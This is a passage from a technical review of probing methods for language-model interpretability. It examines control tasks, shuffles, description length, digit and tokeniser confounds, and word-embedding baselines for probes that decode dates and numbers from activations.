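- The *origin control* gives all activations at one position the same random label. A probe can solve it only by working out the position and remembering the label.
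- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which question recovers becomes random.

| Control | Llama: control AUROC | Llama: selectivity | Qwen: control AUROC | Qwen: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Within-position | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probe can recover the position to some degree and attach arbitrary labels to it. The within-position control shows that knowing the real success rate at each position raises the score only about 0.05 above chance, so position accounts for little of the real score. However, a probe that recognised easy questions would pass both controls, because difficulty depends on the question and not on the position.

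For a date probe, the natural counterpart of position is the last token of the name, because the probe takes its activation there. In an origin-style control, every name ending in the token "ov" would get one random year, say 1412, and every name ending in "ius" another. If a share *q* of held-out names end in a token from the training data, the control R² can be at most about *q*, because the probe can only predict the mean for the rest. A linear probe might come close to that limit, since storing a year for each of *k* tokens means solving *k* linear equations, and 4,096 weights are enough for up to 4,096 tokens if their vectors are linearly independent.

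The within-token version shuffles the real years among names with the same last token, separately in the training and test sets. This removes any link between a particular person and a particular year, but each token keeps its average year, so a probe can still use the fact that names ending in "ius" tend to be Roman. On this control, a probe can score at most the share of the variance in years that lies between tokens.

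Barenholtz's results allow a rough estimate of selectivity. In Llama-2-7B, the R² for year of death was 0.31 from the last token's embedding alone and 0.78 at layer 24. A within-token control would probably score around 0.31 or lower, so selectivity would be at least about 0.47. That would be decent evidence that the probe uses more than the last token, but not that the model encodes the year, because the difference could also come from the rest of the name or from the person's century.

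A control can also assign random targets by surname, or by the creator of a book or song. Gurnee and Tegmark already split their data by creator, so the probe can't reuse a value it memorised for a creator, and a control that assigns targets by creator would again score about zero.

Low or negative selectivity is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage of training for two properties of sentence structure, including how deep a word sits in the grammatical tree. Their control task was easier because its labels depended only on the word, which is easy to read from an activation, while depth depends on the whole sentence. Likewise, a model could encode dates even if a probe scored 0.8 on real years and 0.9 on random years assigned according to the last token.

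### Shuffles, random directions and untrained models

The term "control task" is now used loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring that a word always get the same label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each test question its own random answer and also calls this a control task. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their method from this kind of randomization, which is applied to individual examples and leaves no structure to learn. Several other baselines have similar names but test different things.

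| Method | What the researcher changes | What a clear gap from the real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | One random value for each recurring unit, such as a last token | The probe could do as well by storing a value for each unit |
| Plain shuffle | Real dates reassigned among all names | The procedure gives high scores for any labels |
| Permutation test | The same shuffle, many times | The score is luck |
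| Random direction | A random direction in place of the probe's | Almost any direction would do |
| Untrained model | Random weights in the language model | The tokens and the architecture are enough, without training |

**Plain shuffles.** *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91 for a three-way classification probe on thirteen models. After the labels were randomly shuffled, the average was 0.332, which is chance. In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), shuffling lowered the R² of a regression between activations from close to 1 to close to 0. Such results suggest that the procedure is sound. If a probe had been scored on its own training names by mistake, the shuffled R² would have been well above zero, as in the calculation with 8,000 names. But a shuffle breaks the link between dates and everything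 else, including vocabulary, century and fame, so a probe that read only the vocabulary around a name would also fall to zero.

A permutation test repeats the shuffle *B* times to get a distribution of scores under chance. If *b* of the shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*). Mehrafarin and Konstas used one to check whether their probes transferred better between tasks of the same type, such as two kinds of arithmetic. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.710 within types and 0.654 between types. They shuffled the types among the 25 tasks 100,000 times, and no shuffle gave a difference that large.

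Luck was a serious possibility with only 25 tasks, but it is not with 7,000 held-out people. The correlation between shuffled predictions and the true dates would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.012, so even a correlation of 0.05 would be significant. A tiny p-value does almost nothing to explain why a probe has an R² of 0.8.

The shuffle should also respect any grouping in the data. For example, songs from one album share a date, so researchers should shuffle dates among albums, not among individual songs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this idea to sequences by moving the whole series of labels from one sequence to another. In a bracket-matching task, the control accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432, close to the 0.2423 achievable from position alone, while probes trained on the real labels reached 1.000.

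A researcher can also measure how well random directions in activation space order the names by date. The squared correlation between the dates and the names' positions along a random direction is, on average, roughly the share of the activations' total variance explained by a linear relation with the date. This share may not be close to zero, because if old and modern names differ strongly along the main axes of variation, many random directions will partly separate them. Results vary greatly between directions, so the comparison needs hundreds of them.

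Comparing the probe's direction with a random one is a lenient test, because only the probe's direction was fitted to the dates. A fairer comparison is with the direction of a probe trained on control labels. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe for parts of speech. Probes trained on the real labels from different random starting points converged on almost the same directions, while the directions of control probes varied nearly as much as random directions would.

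An untrained model has the right architecture but random weights. Its activations still differ from name to name, so a probe can use them to recognise tokens and learn which ones go with which dates. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe got 96.6% of the tags right on ELMo's second layer, barely more than the 96.3% it got on this half-random model, but its selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 compared with 20.6. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something else. Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language account of the same work, adds that an untrained baseline doesn't directly measure what the probe can do on its own.

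For numbers, the most useful thing to subtract may be a prediction from simple inputs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's R² between a floor, which is what a stated set of simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg tested this on small models trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, where both limits are known exactly. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and *U* rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Judging by R² alone, the models would wrongly seem to have lost information.

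For the Llama-2-7B date probe, the last token's score of 0.31 could serve as the floor. The ceiling is close to 1 if the name identifies the person, so *U* would be about (0.78 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or 0.68. Unlike a shuffled control, this floor contains real information about dates. Garg also does not normalise when the floor is well below zero, which avoids rewarding overfitting.

### Does the control measure the probe or the model?

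The main objection to control tasks comes from *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022). Hewitt and Liang had reasoned that only the probe can learn random labels. If so, control accuracy should be about the same whatever activations the probe gets. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, both as trained and with its weights randomly reset. They used ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label.

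| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, but it learned the least from random activations, which suggests that it contributes the least on its own.

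The objection is right about the original reasoning, but selectivity can still be treated as a joint property of a probe and a set of activations. Hewitt and Liang already used it that way when they compared ELMo's layers. However, it cannot rank probes by how little they learn on their own.

Selectivity can also mislead when comparing layers. Feucht and colleagues found that the last token of a known name becomes hard to identify within the early layers of Llama-2-7B. A control keyed to last tokens should therefore score lower in the middle layers, which would raise selectivity there even if the real R² stayed the same. Reporting both scores, not just their difference, would make this visible.

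### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to predict labels from activations. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits.

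The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so in the "online" version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without one. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next. They retrain on everything sent so far before each later block. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and eventually 100% of the data. If the probe learns a pattern from a few examples, nearly all the later blocks take few bits to send. If it has to memorise the labels, it saves no bits on a word's label until it has seen that word.

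They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a multilayer probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

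Dates need a probability density in place of a probability for each label. *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* (2023) explains the link: dividing a continuous range into ever finer cells turns a density into a code. Suppose that the probe's prediction for a name is ŷ, and that its errors are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. Sending the year *y* to a precision of δ years then costs

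$$L = \log_2\frac{s\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta} + \frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2s^2\ln 2} \ \text{bits}$$

The precision adds the same constant to every date's code length, so it cancels in a comparison of two codes. With the right *s*, a probe saves ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits per name compared with guessing the mean. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for historical figures had an R² of 0.785 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.835 on the largest, which correspond to savings of 1.11 and 1.30 bits per name.

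An online code for 8,000 names might record each year to a precision of one year and use a uniform code for the first block. In this example, the dates span 3,000 years with a standard deviation of 400 years. The probe's error falls as it trains on more names. The control task gives each name its own random year, so the probe can do no better than predict the mean.

| Names in block | Probe's error *s* (years) | Real dates (bits) | Random years (bits) |
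|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none yet | 5,775 | 5,775 |
| 500 | 300 | 5,138 | 5,345 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 9,691 | 10,691 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 18,552 | 21,382 |
| 4,000 | 120 | 35,816 | 42,764 |
| Total | | 74,972 | 85,957 |

The real dates take about 11,000 fewer bits. If the receiver had started with the final probe, the real dates would have taken 71,632 bits, so learning the probe accounted for about 3,300 bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) interprets this kind of difference as the amount of information the trained weights contain about the data.

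The error *s* in this calculation must come from names outside the probe's training data, for example by leave-one-out cross-validation, because a probe with more weights than names may fit its training names perfectly and give an *s* of zero. Assuming normally distributed errors is also risky for dates. If *s* is 20 years and the probe misplaces one person by 2,000 years, that one error adds over 7,000 bits. A density with heavier tails, such as Student's t, would be safer.

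Description length doesn't solve the problem of names that occur once. The code for their random years is as long as if the probe always guessed the mean, so comparing it with the code for the real dates adds nothing to the real result. The comparison becomes informative if the random years are assigned by last token. The probe can't predict the year for a token it hasn't seen, so it can shorten the code only on later names with that token. If the real dates lie along one strong direction in the activations, a few hundred names may be enough to find it, and the code for the real dates should shorten much sooner.

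## Dates written in the text and the digits that spell them

When a probe's target is a year written in the text, as in "The bridge opened in 1987", the digits determine the year by arithmetic. The floor that Garg subtracts, which is the R² of a prediction from simple inputs, is therefore 1. A probe can score perfectly on such dates even if the model has no internal quantity that corresponds to the year.

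### A year is a weighted sum of its digits

The arithmetic is

$$1987 = 1\times1000 + 9\times100 + 8\times10 + 7$$

To turn this into a linear probe, describe each year by 40 features, ten for each of the four positions. The feature $x_{p,k}$ is 1 if the digit in position *p* is *k*, and 0 otherwise. Then every four-digit year satisfies

$$y = \sum_{p=1}^{4}\sum_{k=0}^{9} 10^{4-p}\,k\;x_{p,k}$$

The features only identify digits. They don't encode that 8 comes after 7, so the digits' numerical values come entirely from the probe's weights.

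A linear probe can recover a four-digit year from a model's activations even if they encode only the separate digits. Suppose digit $k$ in position $p$ adds its own fixed vector $v_{p,k}$ to the activation. The probe needs a weight vector $w$ with $w^\top v_{p,k} = 10^{4-p}k$ for every position and digit. That makes 40 linear equations, and a probe with 4,096 weights can solve them exactly if the 40 vectors are linearly independent.

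Testing on randomly held-out years can show that a probe hasn't memorised whole years, but it does little to rule out a probe that only reads the digits. The first three digits of the years from 1990 to 2024 form only four combinations (199, 200, 201 and 202), so a digit probe needs four values for the decades and nine more for the last digits. If 2013 is missing from the training data, the probe can learn the value of "201" from other years in the 2010s and the value of a final 3 from 1993, 2003 and 2023, and then predict 2013 exactly.

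Better tests use cases where digits and dates come apart:

| Test | Probe that identifies digits | Probe that detects an encoded date |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every year with a 7 in the tens place out of training, then ask for 1975 | About 1947 | About 1975 |
| Train on Gregorian years, then give "27 Rajab 1456 AH", an Islamic date in October 2034 | About 1456 | About 2034 |
| Train on "1987", then write the year in words | No reason to be right | About 1987 |
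| Give "1789" as a number in a sum | About 1789 | No particular year |

The figure of 1947 holds for ridge regression with a very small penalty, an unpenalised intercept, and equal numbers of years for each of the other nine tens digits. The penalty makes the weights for those nine digits average zero and leaves the weight for the unseen 7 at zero. The probe therefore gives the 7 the value of an average tens digit, which is 42 years instead of 70.

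A fifth test fits the same regression to the 40 digit features and compares the scores. The comparison is useful on the years with the unseen 7, where the digit features fail, but not on ordinary held-out years, where they already score 1.

A probe could correctly place a year containing a 7 even if it never saw that digit in training and the model has no representation of the whole year, because the model's vectors for 6, 7 and 8 may already lie in order. The probe is less likely to succeed this way when the test dates use a different notation or calendar.

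### How tokenisers divide a date

Tokenizers split years differently. Llama-2's splits a year into four digits and OLMo2's splits it into two pieces, but in both cases the last token is just the final digit. That digit alone barely predicts the year, with an R² of about 0.02 for 1990 to 2024.

A probe at the last token therefore depends on attention to bring the earlier digits forward. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by putting numbers of two to six tokens into news articles and trying to recover each token from the activation at the last one. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, they recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A year split into two tokens has only one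 earlier token to recover, so its last activation probably identifies every digit.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* measures how badly a tokenizer breaks up a date. Its fragmentation score is

$$F = 0.2\,S + 0.2\,D + 0.1\,\Delta N + 0.5\,\theta$$

*S* is 1 if the tokenizer splits a meaningful unit such as the year, and *D* is 1 if it loses a separator. Δ*N* measures the extra tokens compared with an ideal division into year, month, day and separators, and θ is the cosine distance between the two sets of token counts. The weights come from a regression on five graduate students' ratings of how severely 100 dates were split. The score's rank correlation with their average ratings was 0.89.

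These are four ways of writing 10 October 2034, as the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 divides them:

| Date | Tokens | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| German, "10. Oktober 2034" | 1 / 0 / . / Oktober / 2 / 0 / 3 / 4 | 0.50 |
| English, "October 10, 2034" | October / 1 / 0 / , / 2 / 0 / 3 / 4 | 0.53 |
| English, "10 October 2034" | 1 / 0 / October / 2 / 0 / 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Hausa, "Oktoba 10, 2034" | O / kt / oba / 1 / 0 / , / 2 / 0 / 3 / 4 | 0.78 |

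The Hausa month name breaks into pieces with no meaning of their own, which fits its high score. The scores of the two English forms differ by 0.22, which is odd because Gemma 3 splits the day, month and year identically in both.

### A straight line through 35 years

The same study compared how well fragmentation and the internal arrangement of years predict a model's ability to reason about dates. It measured the arrangement by "linearity", the R² of its regression for the years 1990 to 2024, fitted to each year's average activation across the three date formats.

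The study doesn't mention held-out years or a regularization penalty for the regression. With thousands of features and only 35 points, ordinary least squares would normally give every model an R² of 1, even if the 35 dates were replaced with random numbers. But the study correlates the linearity scores with accuracy, so the scores must have varied between models. Some undescribed step must have kept the fit from being perfect, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

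Testing on held-out years would have fixed the overfitting, but the probe could still have read the year from its digits. In the three formats, 3 July 2023 appears as "2023-07-03", "03/07/2023" and "03 July 2023". The year has the same four digits in each, so averaging over the formats removes the effect of format but not the effect of the digits.

The study's plots of the activations are somewhat better evidence. They show the 35 averages for a Qwen3 model along the directions in which the averages vary most, which the method finds without using the years. In the first layer, the path from year to year is chaotic. By layer 21, it is nearly straight for English, German and Chinese, though not for Hausa. Arbitrary digit vectors would tend to produce a path that repeats part of its shape every ten years, as the last digit cycles from 0 to 9. The plots suggest some graded order, but they are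 two-dimensional and don't include a measure of how much variation they leave out.

To compare the two factors, the study fitted a regression to 285,000 answers that 19 models gave to 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. The regression accounted for question difficulty and overall model ability. The coefficients below are for standardised scores, so they can be compared directly.

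| Languages | Factor | Coefficient | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, Hausa | Fragmentation | −0.126 | below 0.001 |
| English, German, Chinese | Linearity | 0.087 | below 0.001 |
| English, German, Chinese | Fragmentation | 0.009 | 0.056 |

Fragmentation predicted failure in the two languages with less training text, while linearity predicted success in the other three. In date arithmetic, the correlation between a tokenizer's fragmentation of dates and accuracy was −0.97 for Hausa and −0.17 for English. The study's explanation is that English training text contains enough split-up dates for models to learn to reassemble them.

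The 285,000 answers make the result look firmer than it is, because they share only 95 linearity scores if each model has one score per language. Better training might lead a model both to represent years more linearly and to answer more accurately, without one causing the other, and the study describes its evidence as correlational. Fragmentation also does not explain why models do worse in Hausa than in English. For Gregorian dates, every tokenizer in the study has a higher average fragmentation score in English than in Hausa (0.44 against 0.33 for Gemma 3).

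### Inserted and banned time phrases

A surface cue doesn't have to be a digit. Gupta and Shenk trained probes to tell short-term sentences from long-term ones, and used them to find the direction for their graded durations. They built the sentences in two ways.

Each example in the explicit condition started as a neutral sentence, such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings", into which one phrase from a fixed list was inserted. The list had seven short-term phrases, including "this afternoon" and "right now", and six long-term ones, including "in five years" and "in a decade". The instructions for generating the sentences also banned words such as "urgent" and "strategic", whose tone might have revealed the answer. In about 97% of cases, deleting the phrase restored the neutral sentence exactly.

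Sentences in the implicit condition could not contain time words. The short-term sentence might be "The household is covering seasonal utility costs", and its long-term partner "The household is developing a tax-optimized estate plan." To tell which is which, a reader has to know roughly how long each activity takes.

Across seven models, the probe's accuracy at the best layer was between 98.8% and 99.5% for both kinds of sentence. With shuffled labels, accuracy averaged between 49.4% and 50.5% in every case. Gupta and Shenk concluded that the probe's capacity could not explain any of its accuracy.

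That is correct about the probe's capacity, but shuffling the labels doesn't test whether the probe relies on the surface cue. In the explicit condition, a probe can solve the task by recognising 13 phrases and memorising the label, "short" or "long", for each. Every phrase occurs in more than 700 sentences, so a random split puts all 13 in both the training and the validation data. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and both the phrases and any real representation of duration, so accuracy falls to chance whichever one the probe had relied on.

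Gupta and Shenk included the cue in one condition and excluded it from the other, yet the shuffled scores were the same. A control that assigned a random label to each phrase would have been more informative. A linear probe could probably learn almost any assignment of two labels to 13 phrases, so selectivity in the explicit condition would be close to zero. They could also have trained the probe on 12 phrases and tested it on the remaining one, but they describe no such split.

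The depth of the best layer does separate the conditions. It came earlier for explicit sentences in all seven models:

| Model | Explicit (share of depth) | Implicit (share of depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.39 |

In Gemma2-2B, probe accuracy on the explicit sentences peaked at layer 1 of 26. The probe used the activation at the end of the sentence, normally a full stop, so by that layer attention had already copied enough from the time phrase to identify it. Gupta and Shenk interpret the later peaks for implicit sentences as the point where the model has inferred the duration from stored information about the activity. The order of the peaks fits this interpretation, but accuracy was so close to 100% that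 a handful of sentences could move a peak by several layers. Words such as "estate" and "plan" may also be cues by themselves.

The models' own answers are another reason not to equate probe accuracy with understanding. Gupta and Shenk gave each model two solved examples and asked it to label the sentences. Pythia-12B labelled 62.7% of the explicit sentences correctly, while a probe on its activations reached 99.0%. A model can fail such a test because it handles the prompt badly, but the probe would reach 99% even if Pythia's activations encoded only which phrase the sentence contained.

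### Do digits fade in the middle layers?

Probing later layers may not avoid the problem, because token identity can still be decodable there. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token from its activation at every layer. Accuracy was high in the early layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, then dropped again near the end.

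However, their probes covered all the words in Wikipedia text, and the results seem to differ for numbers. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to identify numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Their best probes were over 90% accurate in most layers of six models, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. Probing the middle layers, where date probes usually do best, is therefore a poor way to rule out that a probe is reading the digits.

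These probes also had to name numbers that were absent from their training data. A lookup table of tokens cannot do this. Štefánik and colleagues gave the probe a built-in assumption that models represent numbers by waves. For each candidate number *n*, it computes a score

$$s_n = \sum_k c_k\,a_k \sin(f_k n + \phi_k)$$

and chooses the number with the highest score. The coefficients $c_k$ are weighted sums of the activation, while training sets the height $a_k$, frequency $f_k$ and phase $\phi_k$ of each wave. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it carries the last digit. A much slower wave separates 40 from 400. Together they can identify a number exactly, and because they continue smoothly between the training numbers, the probe can also place numbers it has never seen.

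So number tokens do have an internal order, which might let a date probe pass the test with the missing 7. But this order applies to individual tokens, and a year can be split across several. OLMo2 splits 1987 into 198 and 7, and a linear probe can compute 10 × 198 + 7 from separate codes for the two smaller numbers. The probe would then predict unseen years correctly even if the model never combined the tokens into a year.

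Days and months allow a test without digits. Štefánik and colleagues trained the wave probe on six days of the week and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each day. It placed six of the seven days correctly in all six models, and 11 of the 12 months. The misplaced item was always the first on the list, even when they reversed the order, so they attribute the error to the probe's formula. They report the best validation scores, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But the spelling of "Wednesday" doesn't indicate that it falls between Tuesday and Thursday, so the order must come from what the models learned about these words.

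### The same number in two notations

The clearest test of notation transfer used plain numbers. Yuchi and colleagues reported an R² above 0.998 for Mistral-7B with a probe trained on both ordinary notation (570) and scientific notation (5.7 × 10²).

Much of that score could come from length. The numbers had between two and nine digits, with equally many of each length. If they are evenly spread within each length, length alone gives an R² of about 0.988. In scientific notation the exponent gives the length, and the probe uses the activation at the numeral's last token, where the exponent is. The score is about 0.01 higher than length alone would give. That means the probe also accounted for more than four-fifths of the variation among numbers of the same length, but it could have done so using the leading digits.

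A single probe trained on both notations can also decode both when the model encodes them differently. Suppose ordinary numerals vary along one set of directions in the activations and scientific numerals vary along another set at right angles to it. If $w_1$ decodes the first kind and $w_2$ the second, each within its own set of directions, then the probe $w_1 + w_2$ decodes both, because the output of each part doesn't vary with numerals in the other notation.

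Training on one notation and testing on the other avoids this. A probe trained on ordinary notation and tested on scientific notation had an R² of 0.56, and the reverse gave 0.34. The two codes therefore overlap, but much less than 0.998 would suggest. A low transfer score does not rule out a shared direction, because nothing in training on one notation favors a direction that works for both. Yuchi and colleagues make this point about their own probes, which they describe as overfitted to specific prompts. A probe trained and tested on numbers in scientific papers had an R² of 0.51.

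The text a probe is trained on also affects how well it works on other text. In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues found that number probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, while probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences. A date probe trained on one template, such as "In 1987 there", could easily do poorly on other sentences too.

### A direction for years in OLMo2-7B

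van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the year in OLMo2-7B by changing activations instead of fitting a regression. They took two prompts with different years, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 3120, there". They then replaced the first activation's position along one direction with the second's, and left everything else unchanged. Training adjusted the direction until the model chose the verb tense that suited the second year. The method is called distributed alignment search.

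One direction worked at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction gave the right tense in 14% of pairs, the same share in which both years called for the same tense. The years ran from 1000 to 4000, but the direction only had to separate the past from the present and future, which it could do even if it put 1200 and 1900 at the same point.

They then tested whether the direction was about time. They took activations from four-digit numbers in nine sums, such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", and inserted each number's position along the direction into the year prompts. In another test, they wrote the original prompt in capitals. The table shows how often the model chose the tense that fitted the inserted number.

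| Layer | Number from a sum | Year prompt in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 18 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In the early layers, transfer from numbers in sums was perfect. The direction in those layers seems to measure the size of a four-digit number, or at least whether it looks like a past year, and the context hardly matters. Transfer from sums declines in later layers, so van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the direction becomes specific to dates there.

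That conclusion is less secure because the success rate also fell for the prompt in capitals, "IN 1960 THERE", which is still about time. Up to layer 18, its rate was lower than the rate for sums. Part of the decline must come from the direction becoming more sensitive to any change in the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt in capitals also requires different output tokens ("WAS" instead of "was"). The rate for sums reached zero by layer 30, but by then the direction no longer worked well for ordinary years either.

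The nine numbers in the sums also ranged only from 1066 to 2001, which would all be past years for a model whose training data ended in 2023. Testing a number such as 3500 would have shown whether the direction can also push the model towards "will".

van Adrichem and colleagues also tried prompts that named an event and left out its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". If the model recalled 2026 and treated it like a written year, it should have favoured "is" or "will". In the 1B and 7B OLMo2 models, before and after instruction tuning, the past tense dominated for all 29 events, including those still in the future. Texts that begin "During the Winter Olympics" usually describe Games that are over, and this habit of wording may have outweighed a date that the model did recall. The experiment gives no sign, though, that a recalled date affects the verb in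 the way that written digits do.

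## Names, word associations and the static-embedding baseline

A name can hint at a date even though it contains no digits. "Æthelred" suggests Anglo-Saxon England, and the title "Pharaoh" suggests ancient Egypt. Modern first names go in and out of fashion, and *The Secret Lives of Names?* (Ye and Skiena, 2019) gives Fannie and Caitlin as examples from different generations. A probe for recalled dates could use such clues even if the language model had never learned when anyone died.

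Some of the clues are in the spelling, such as the Roman ending "ius", and others are in the words that occur near the name. Writers tend to mention Æthelred alongside Danes and abbots, and Sagan alongside planets and television. Static word embeddings such as Word2Vec and GloVe record only the neighbouring words, because they treat each word as a unit and ignore its letters.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

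Word2Vec's training adjusts each word's vector until it predicts the words nearby. Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, write the probability of finding word *c* near word *i* as

$$P(c \mid i) = \frac{\exp(v_i^\top u_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(v_i^\top u_{c'})}$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for word *i* and $u_c$ is a second vector that represents *c* as a neighbour. Two words with similar neighbours need similar predictions, so they end up with similar vectors. If Fannie and Ethel appear in the same kinds of text, their vectors will be close together.

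In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) sorted American first names into 12 clusters using only their word vectors, after removing names such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect the month and the state. In three widely used sets of vectors, the clusters differed by age as well as by gender and race. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) compares the most common names of the early 1900s with those of the late 1900s and early 2000s, and reports that these names correlate with words about age.

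Earlier tests of how much information such statistics contain used geography. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, measured how similar the contexts of 50 large American cities were in three newspapers. They arranged the cities on a plane so that cities with similar contexts were close together, without using any geographic coordinates. One axis of the plane correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44).

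Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict city coordinates from Word2Vec and from five language models. Only the larger BERT model beat Word2Vec with a linear probe, and no language model did with a small neural network as the probe. The probes' average errors were thousands of kilometres. According to Barenholtz, Gurnee and Tegmark criticised this work as limited to small models and a few hundred cities. The models were small, but the dataset had 3,527 cities. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own data.

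### Dating people from averaged word vectors

Barenholtz did so, using Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures. The baseline has four steps:

1. Split each name into words and look up each word's vector, a list of 300 numbers, in a published set.
2. Average the vectors. Leave out names with no word in the set, which are 2% to 3% of the total.
3. Fit the same kind of ridge probe to the years of death of the people in Gurnee and Tegmark's training set.
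4. Compute R² on their test set and compare it with the score of a probe on a language model's activations.

Averaging makes this probe very simple. If a name has *m* words with vectors $v_1$ to $v_m$, the prediction is

$$w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(w^\top v_j + b\big)$$

The bracket on the right is the year the probe would predict for one word alone. The probe's prediction is therefore the average of the years for each word. For "Blanche of Castile", it averages the years for "Blanche", "of" and "Castile".

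Some of those years may reflect a particular person. GloVe was trained on Wikipedia and news articles, where many mentions of "Sagan" probably refer to Carl Sagan, so the word's vector may contain a lot of information about him. The baseline can therefore reflect facts about individuals as well as fashions in naming.

These are the results on about 7,300 held-out people:

| Input to the probe | R² for year of death |
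|---|---|
| Word2Vec, averaged over the name's words | 0.42 |
| GloVe, averaged | 0.50 |
| fastText (a third set of word vectors), averaged | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the last token | 0.31 |
| Pythia-2.8B, embedding of the last token | 0.34 |
| Either model, embeddings averaged over all the name's tokens | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.78 |

The averaged word vectors reach 54% to 73% of Llama's R², although no network processes the name. A researcher who reported only the R² of 0.78 might attribute all of it to the model's layers.

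Part of Llama's rise in R² from 0.31 to 0.78 could come from gathering the name's other tokens. But averaging the embeddings of all the tokens raises R² only to 0.52, about the level of the static word vectors, so the remaining 0.26 must come from further processing. Llama still scores 0.76 when Barenholtz reduces its activations to 300 principal components, so the larger number of features does not explain this gain.

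One thing that layers can do and averaging cannot is combine words. Martin Luther died in 1546 and Martin Luther King in 1968. For a probe on averaged vectors to get both right, the years for "Martin" and "Luther" must average 1546, and the year for "King" must be

$$3 \times 1968 - 2 \times 1546 = 2812$$

That would ruin its predictions for everyone else called King. A language model can instead compute a different vector for the whole name.

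For places, averaged word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.87 for Llama-2-7B. The vectors for eastern place names were closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", which correlate with longitude even though they contain no coordinates.

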